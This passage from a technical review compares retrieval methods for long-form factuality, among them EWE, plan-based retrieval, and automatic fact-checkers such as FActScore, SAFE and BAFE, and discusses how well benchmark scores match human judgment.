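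EWE's advantage was also much smaller with the 8B model. It beat single retrieval by 1.4 points on LongFact, 1.3 on FAVA, 1.6 on AlpacaFact and 0.8 on biographies. On AlpacaFact, it was only 0.2 points better than the same model with no retrieval. Chen and colleagues think the smaller model is less able to use the feedback and may not correct a sentence when rewriting it.

An answer can score well on factuality without addressing the request, so GPT-4o compared each answer with one that the 70B model had written without retrieval and picked the better one. EWE's answers won about 50% of the time on every set, so they were about as helpful as those written without retrieval. Answers from single retrieval won 37% to 49% of the time, and DRAGIN's won 32% to 38%. With the 8B model, EWE's win rates ranged from 21.5% to 40.5%, close to those of the 8B model without retrieval.

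The win rates don't correct for length, so EWE may have won some comparisons because its responses were longer. Chen and colleagues used uncorrected win rates because they found that correcting for length could conflate the effects of length with those of hallucination.

The largest gain with the 70B model was on biographies, which is surprising because a single search for the person's name should already work well there. The single-retrieval baseline may have been weak. It raised F1 on biographies by only 6.7 points, whereas Luo and colleagues' retrieved passages raised Qwen3-14B's F1 by 44 points. The two experiments calculate recall differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a poor first search would exaggerate the benefit of repeated searching.

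Single retrieval and EWE both retrieved passages from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages, but EWE's checker also used Google. Some of EWE's lead could therefore come from information that was unavailable to single retrieval.

The choice of retrieval sources can affect scores more than the choice of method. On 50 LongFact prompts, EWE scored 67.9 with Wikipedia alone, 70.8 with C4 alone and 74.8 with both. Adding C4 to Wikipedia therefore raised the score by 6.9 points, more than twice EWE's lead over single retrieval on the full LongFact set. But adding C4 didn't help on AlpacaFact or FAVA. Scores from 50-prompt samples are also imprecise, since EWE scored 53.3 on the AlpacaFact sample and 66.9 on all 241 AlpacaFact prompts.

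### How often to search and check

Chen and colleagues also varied how often EWE searched and checked, again on 50 LongFact prompts. Searching more often generally raised F1, though not at every interval they tried. They suggest that very frequent searches can fill the memory with irrelevant or conflicting passages. Checking more often always raised F1.

EWE did better when it searched only if the model's uncertainty passed a moderate threshold than when it searched at fixed intervals. Using uncertainty to time the checks also gave higher scores than the standard interval, with fewer checks, when the threshold was well chosen. These experiments compared many thresholds on the same 50 prompts, so the best ones probably look somewhat better than they are.

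Keeping too many units in memory also lowered precision, probably because old passages remained after the text had moved on to another topic. Short units gave better precision but worse recall than long ones. Stricter standards for admitting passages improved both precision and recall at first, but beyond a certain point they excluded too much and recall fell. These results support giving the model a small amount of evidence that suits the current sentence, which is also the idea behind DKGen.

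### When the checker also gives the score

EWE's checker extracts and judges claims with the same models that VeriScore uses to score the finished answers, and both search Google for evidence. EWE can therefore revise its sentences until these models judge them to be supported, even where that judgment is wrong.

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false. A checker misses 40% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, so it accepts 85% of all the claims. If the system replaces every rejected claim until the checker accepts the replacement, precision measured by the same checker rises from 85% to 100%, but the share of claims that are actually true rises only from 90% to 95.3%.

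A different checker with equally high error rates but different mistakes would instead understate the gain. It would score the first text at 85% and the revised one at about 88%, so a real gain of 5 points would look like less than 3. Imperfect scoring therefore tends to understate a method's improvement unless the method uses the scorer, in which case it tends to exaggerate it.

EWE is a milder case than this example. Its answers to the 50 LongFact prompts had a VeriScore precision of 72.1%, so the judge did not count many of the claims as supported. But the overlap could still account for part of a lead of 0.9 to 5.9 points.

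Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out with human judgments. Six people judged whether sentences from 100 EWE samples and 100 single-retrieval samples were factual. VeriScore's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for EWE and 0.61 for single retrieval, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that using VeriScore during writing really did make the answers more factual.

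The result is reassuring but doesn't establish much. It rests on 120 annotations, 25 of which were left out because the annotator couldn't decide, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.65 means little. More importantly, the paper reports how well people agreed with VeriScore, but not how many sentences they judged factual in each system's answers, which would have shown directly whether EWE was more accurate and by how much.

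### Is it the checking or the repeated retrieval?

EWE differs from single retrieval in at least three ways: it stores passages in separate memory units, searches again for each sentence, and checks what it has written. Adding these features one at a time would separate their effects. Chen and colleagues tested repeated retrieval without checking, but only on 50 LongFact prompts, and they show the results in a graph without giving scores. They don't report scores for EWE with only the separate memory units.

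Among the kinds of feedback compared, adding the passages that the checker had found to EWE's memory worked best. Giving the model a list of false claims to avoid worked less well, and the model sometimes repeated a claim from the list with a note that it was not factual. When EWE deleted failed sentences and tried again without feedback, the score still improved slightly. Rejecting sentences therefore seems to help a little by itself, and providing the evidence behind the rejection seems to help more.

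| 50 LongFact prompts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 65.8 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Single retrieval | 70.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 |
| EWE, best kind of feedback | 72.1 | 79.4 | 74.8 |

EWE improved recall over single retrieval by 3.8 points and precision by only 1.4, which is unexpected for a method meant to remove false statements. It apparently helped mainly by giving the model more supported facts to write about. Some other kinds of feedback raised precision to between 77% and 78%, but their recall fell below that of single retrieval, and their F1 was between 72.2 and 73.9.

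Checking can also lower F1, as it did with another method in the same experiments. In chain-of-verification, a model writes a draft, generates and answers questions to verify it, and then revises it. Chen and colleagues added retrieved passages to the verification step. With the 70B model, this method's F1 was 67.4 on LongFact and 38.2 on biographies, both more than five points below single retrieval. It often produced short answers with high precision but low recall.

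The best explanation of EWE's results is therefore that most of the improvement comes from new evidence, which the checker helps to find. The checker searches for one claim at a time, which may find better passages than searching with a whole sentence. If so, DRAGIN failed because it retrieved the wrong passages, not because repeated retrieval can't help. This remains a guess until someone tests a version of EWE that runs the checker's searches but never rejects a sentence.

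### How well the automatic scores match human judgment

Many of these differences are only a few points, and the automatic checkers make many more mistakes than that. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, three people independently judged 786 claims from biographies with full access to the internet. The verdict of the majority served as the correct answer for testing three checkers:

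| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against only one Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page for Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography, doesn't mention it, although the film's own page does. FActScore also has trouble with claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked without knowing which film is meant. Some of its disagreements with the human annotators aren't strictly mistakes, because FActScore was designed to test whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the annotators could use any source.

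SAFE makes five Google searches for every claim, while BAFE makes at most one. BAFE's developers think SAFE's extra searches often return duplicates or misleading snippets, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Percentage agreement can make a checker look better than it is when most claims are true. If 90% of the claims in a set were true, a checker that accepted everything would agree with people 90% of the time while detecting no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so it is more informative.

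Small differences between systems can still be meaningful. If a checker is equally likely to mislabel the claims of both systems, its errors mostly shrink the difference between them. The comparison is less reliable when the systems write different kinds of text. A system that retrieves again as it writes will tend to include more obscure details, and a checker that uses only one Wikipedia page may reject them even when they are true. FActScore could therefore underestimate the accuracy of FLARE and Self-RAG relative to single retrieval.

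### Models that search the web

Search-enabled models from the large laboratories make few errors on these benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and its predecessor, o3, on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. An o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and then used a browsing tool to mark each one true, false or unsure. The error rates come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*:

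| False claims (%) | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no browsing | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3, browsing | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Browsing helped most on biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors in both models. Even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 with browsing, so using a better model can reduce errors more than adding web access.

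OpenAI didn't test the same models with a single retrieval, so these figures show how accurate a model with a browsing tool can be, but not whether it needed to search more than once. They also can't be compared with the VeriScore results for Llama, because the grader and its rules for counting errors are different.

The error rate on FActScore biographies is 1%, so a new method can gain little precision there. A grader that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would produce about the same rate even if every claim were true. Error rates are higher on prompts representative of real conversations. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's. On average, gpt-5-thinking's answers contained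 7.2 correct claims and o3's contained 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking didn't achieve its lower error rate by writing much less.

The grader for the real conversations agreed with people on only 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader was usually better than the people at identifying errors. If so, human judgments aren't a perfect standard for testing checkers either.

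### Important facts that the answer leaves out

As errors become rare, omissions matter more. Precision does not measure omissions, and VeriScore's recall measures them only roughly, because it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they state. A biography of Marie Curie could leave out her Nobel Prizes and still get full recall if it contained enough supported claims about her family and education.

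Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the conventional target number of claims with a list of facts. Their system retrieves documents about the request, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the request and for its salience, meaning its importance to the subject as a whole. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the system adds them to get the importance wₖ of fact k. Weighted recall is

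R = (sum of wₖ over the facts in the answer) / (sum of wₖ over all the facts)

If the list has three facts with importance 2, 1 and 0.5, an answer that includes only the last two has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 43%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not compare retrieval methods. The models were fairly good at including the single most important fact but less reliable at covering the full list of facts. The researchers conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and one other set of prompts, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

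The absolute scores are hard to interpret. No model exceeded 14.1% precision on biographies, far below the usual FActScore results, because a claim counted as correct only if the documents retrieved for that request supported it. The method therefore depends on a good initial search, much as single retrieval does.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark from Meta called GAMUT, with 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a list, checked by people, of about 15 items that a good answer should cover, grouped by importance. Some items accept any two or three examples from a longer list, or require steps to be in the right order, which a list of separate facts can't express. Contradicting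 an item lowers the score more than leaving it out.

| Model | GAMUT score | Items missing | Items contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% |

Omissions were far more common than contradictions in all 14 models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest items but ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro because it left more out. A test of precision alone could easily have reversed their order. Some omissions came from failing to recognize the object in the photograph, since Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when the question named it. Gemini also helped write the lists and judged the answers, but using Claude as the judge gave the same ranking.

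A sentence-by-sentence system could do badly on such a test because it retrieves evidence that suits the text so far, and nothing ensures that it eventually covers every important topic. If the third sentence goes into the details of someone's early career, the next search will probably return more of the same.

### Searching first and writing afterwards

The alternative is to decide what the answer should cover, search for each part, and then write the whole answer. *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach against retrieving once. The system searches for the subject's name, writes an outline with a short description of each paragraph, and turns each description into several questions. It searches for the answers, then writes the text in one pass from everything it has found.

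They compared the two methods on biographies of well-known people and of researchers, most of whom have no Wikipedia page, as well as on descriptions of past and recent events. The score is the share of sentences that the retrieved text supports, according to the same TRUE model that Stolfo and the creators of ReClaim used. These are the results for the larger of two Google models:

| Supported sentences (%) | Well-known people | Researchers | Past events | Recent news |
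|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 86.7 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| Single retrieval, twice the results | 85.7 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Outline first, then search | 94.3 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 96.9 |

Planning raised the share of supported sentences by about 7 or 8 points. The texts were about as long as those from single retrieval or longer, so the gain didn't come from writing less. Retrieving twice as many results with the original query made this model's texts slightly less grounded, so the benefit came from better queries rather than more retrieved text. When the system wrote its questions without an outline, the share of recent news texts in which every sentence had support fell from 87.2% to 68.6%, close to the 67.3% for single retrieval.

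A smaller open model, Mistral 7B, benefited less. Planning raised its share of supported sentences from 70.5% to between 73.5% and 76.7%, depending on how the system presented the evidence, while doubling the search results alone raised it to 76.6%. The texts were also short, at around 100 tokens for the Google models. The score measures whether the retrieved evidence supports each sentence, which doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true.

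These results make the case for generating text sentence by sentence less clear, because a one-pass system can also get specific evidence for each part of an answer if it plans its searches in advance. The summarization experiments suggest that it can still lose track of a passage before using it, and it can't search for something that comes up only during writing. But it writes the text as a whole and is less likely to miss a major topic.

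Neither Godbole and colleagues nor the EWE paper compared the two approaches directly. A controlled test would give both the same model, search engine and number of searches, and measure omissions as well as errors. The RAGLAB experiments by Zhang and colleagues include a rough version of this comparison. Besides FLARE, they tested Self-Ask, which works through follow-up questions before giving its answer and was designed for questions with several steps. With GPT-3.5, Self-Ask scored 86.7% on FActScore, three points above FLARE and two above single retrieval. With the two Llama models it scored 49.3% and 73.6%, well below both other methods, so the advantage of searching first may depend on how well the model can plan.
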